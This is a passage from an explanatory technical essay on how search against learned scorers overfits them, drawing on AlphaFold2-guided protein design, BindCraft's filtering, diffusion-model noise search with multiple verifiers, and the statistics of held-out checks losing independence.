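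A score that rises unusually fast can be a warning. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* used AlphaFold2 to guide the evolution of proteins that coil like a spring. One family of designs reached high confidence in as few as five generations, much faster than the others, and then failed in the laboratory. The paper suggests that the search had converged on structures that AlphaFold2 rates highly but real proteins cannot form.

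### Filtering with a predictor the search did not use

*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes how BindCraft, a system for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, computationally checks its own designs. The search follows gradients through the version of AlphaFold2 trained on complexes of several proteins. ProteinMPNN or a variant of it then rewrites the parts of the sequence that do not touch the target. Finally, the version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins predicts the complex again, and BindCraft rejects the design if this prediction has low confidence or puts the designed protein in a different place.

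The single-protein version was not trained on complexes, so it cannot have learned the other version's mistakes about them from the same examples. But the two networks are closely related and could share other errors.

According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers report laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. These rates are far higher than Wicky and colleagues got from their first sequences. But the tasks differ, and BindCraft rewrites sequences as well as filtering them, so the success rates alone do not show how much the filter contributed. Measuring that would require testing some of the rejected designs in the laboratory.

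The check is more clearly separate from the search when the search uses no learned predictor. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* examined binders that researchers had already designed with Rosetta and tested. The data suggested that using AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold as a final filter could considerably raise the success rate. How well a given measure predicted success varied by target, so a filter that worked for one target protein may not work for another.

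### Searching over starting noise

In image generation, researchers can compare the score that a search optimized with several that it did not. When a diffusion model adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched over the starting noise of the image generator FLUX.1-dev for 200 prompts. Their simplest method was best-of-n search, with a budget of about 96 images per prompt.

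The searches used three verifiers. One predicts how people would rate an image's looks, CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts human preferences more generally. A combined verifier ranked the candidates on each of these and picked the one with the best average rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that was not used in any search, graded the chosen images out of 100.

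| Search on | Looks | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Looks | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Combined verifier | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching for either good looks or a match with the prompt reduced the other by about 2%, while the language model's grade rose in every case. Ma and colleagues call overfitting to a verifier's biases "verifier hacking", but it was mild here. They point out that the generator does not change, so the chosen images are still ones it would produce anyway. This amount of pressure was therefore still worthwhile by the held-out measures.

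Results from two methods that refined candidates in small steps supported this. These methods raised the optimized scores less than best-of-n did in almost every case, and the language model also graded their images lower. With the combined verifier, the grades were 87.25 and 86.84, versus 88.18 for best-of-n.

The combined verifier got the highest grade, but on a second benchmark, which tests whether an image has the requested colours, shapes and arrangement, ImageReward alone beat it in all six categories. Searching with the verifier for good looks gave worse results than no search in five of the six, and Ma and colleagues blame that component for the combination's weaker results. Adding a verifier thus helped when the final evaluation measured looks and hurt when it did not. The combination was an average, so these results do not test vetoes.

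In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Ma and colleagues searched for images that a classifier labelled confidently. As the search grew, the Inception score rose but the images became less varied. No check on single images can catch this failure, because each image could pass every test on its own. The loss of variety was detectable only with a measure of the whole set, such as FID.

### How a held-out check wears out

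A check stays held out only as long as nobody selects on its results. Suppose a team optimizes molecules against a liver network and tests the winner with a second network that wrongly passes 1% of harmful molecules. If the winner fails, the team changes some settings and tries again. If every winner is harmful and the second network's errors are independent, the chance that one has passed after $k$ attempts is

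$$1-(1-0.01)^k.$$

This is 10% after ten attempts, 50% after about 70 and 95% after 300. The team never put the second network into the product, but their own decisions made it part of the search.

Graded scores similarly become less reliable as they are reused. If $k$ designs are equally good and a check's errors follow a normal distribution, the highest-scoring design will on average be overrated by 1.5 standard deviations of that error when $k$ is 10, 2.2 when it is 50 and 3.0 when it is 500. Because the overrating grows slowly, a check can remain fairly reliable over a few dozen comparisons between finished designs.

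Wicky and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaFold2 worked as a filter because dozens of evaluations per shape make overfitting much less likely than the hundreds in the original search. The number of evaluations seems to be only part of the explanation, since in the figures above, going from 500 to 50 reduces the expected error by only about a quarter. The source of the candidates probably mattered more. The original search built each sequence by repeatedly changing the previous one to improve its AlphaFold2 scores, while ProteinMPNN generated sequences without using those scores.

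The stopping rule that Renz and colleagues proposed also makes the check somewhat less independent, because the designer then uses the control scores to choose which molecules to keep. This puts little optimization pressure on the control scores, since the designer makes only one choice per run, among similar stages. Running the search with 100 different settings and keeping the run with the best control score would apply much more pressure.

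Choosing the check is also a kind of selection. If researchers try many filters on old laboratory results and report the one that best separates successes from failures, some of that filter's apparent accuracy is luck. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* therefore applied its filters to four new targets, where nobody knew in advance which measures would be predictive, and prepared about 80,000 designs for testing.

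Designers can also use the failures that a check finds to retrain the verifier. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) notes that a search over images can expose a verifier's weaknesses, and that training on those images could make the verifier more robust. But a verifier retrained on the held-out check's verdicts will tend to repeat the check's errors, so the designer needs a different check to measure the improvement.

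Laboratory tests can mislead in the same way if a team measures 96 proteins once each and reports the highest yield. But much of a laboratory's error is random, so testing the winner again will usually expose a lucky result. A trained network normally gives the same molecule the same wrong score every time, so scoring it again usually won't expose the error.
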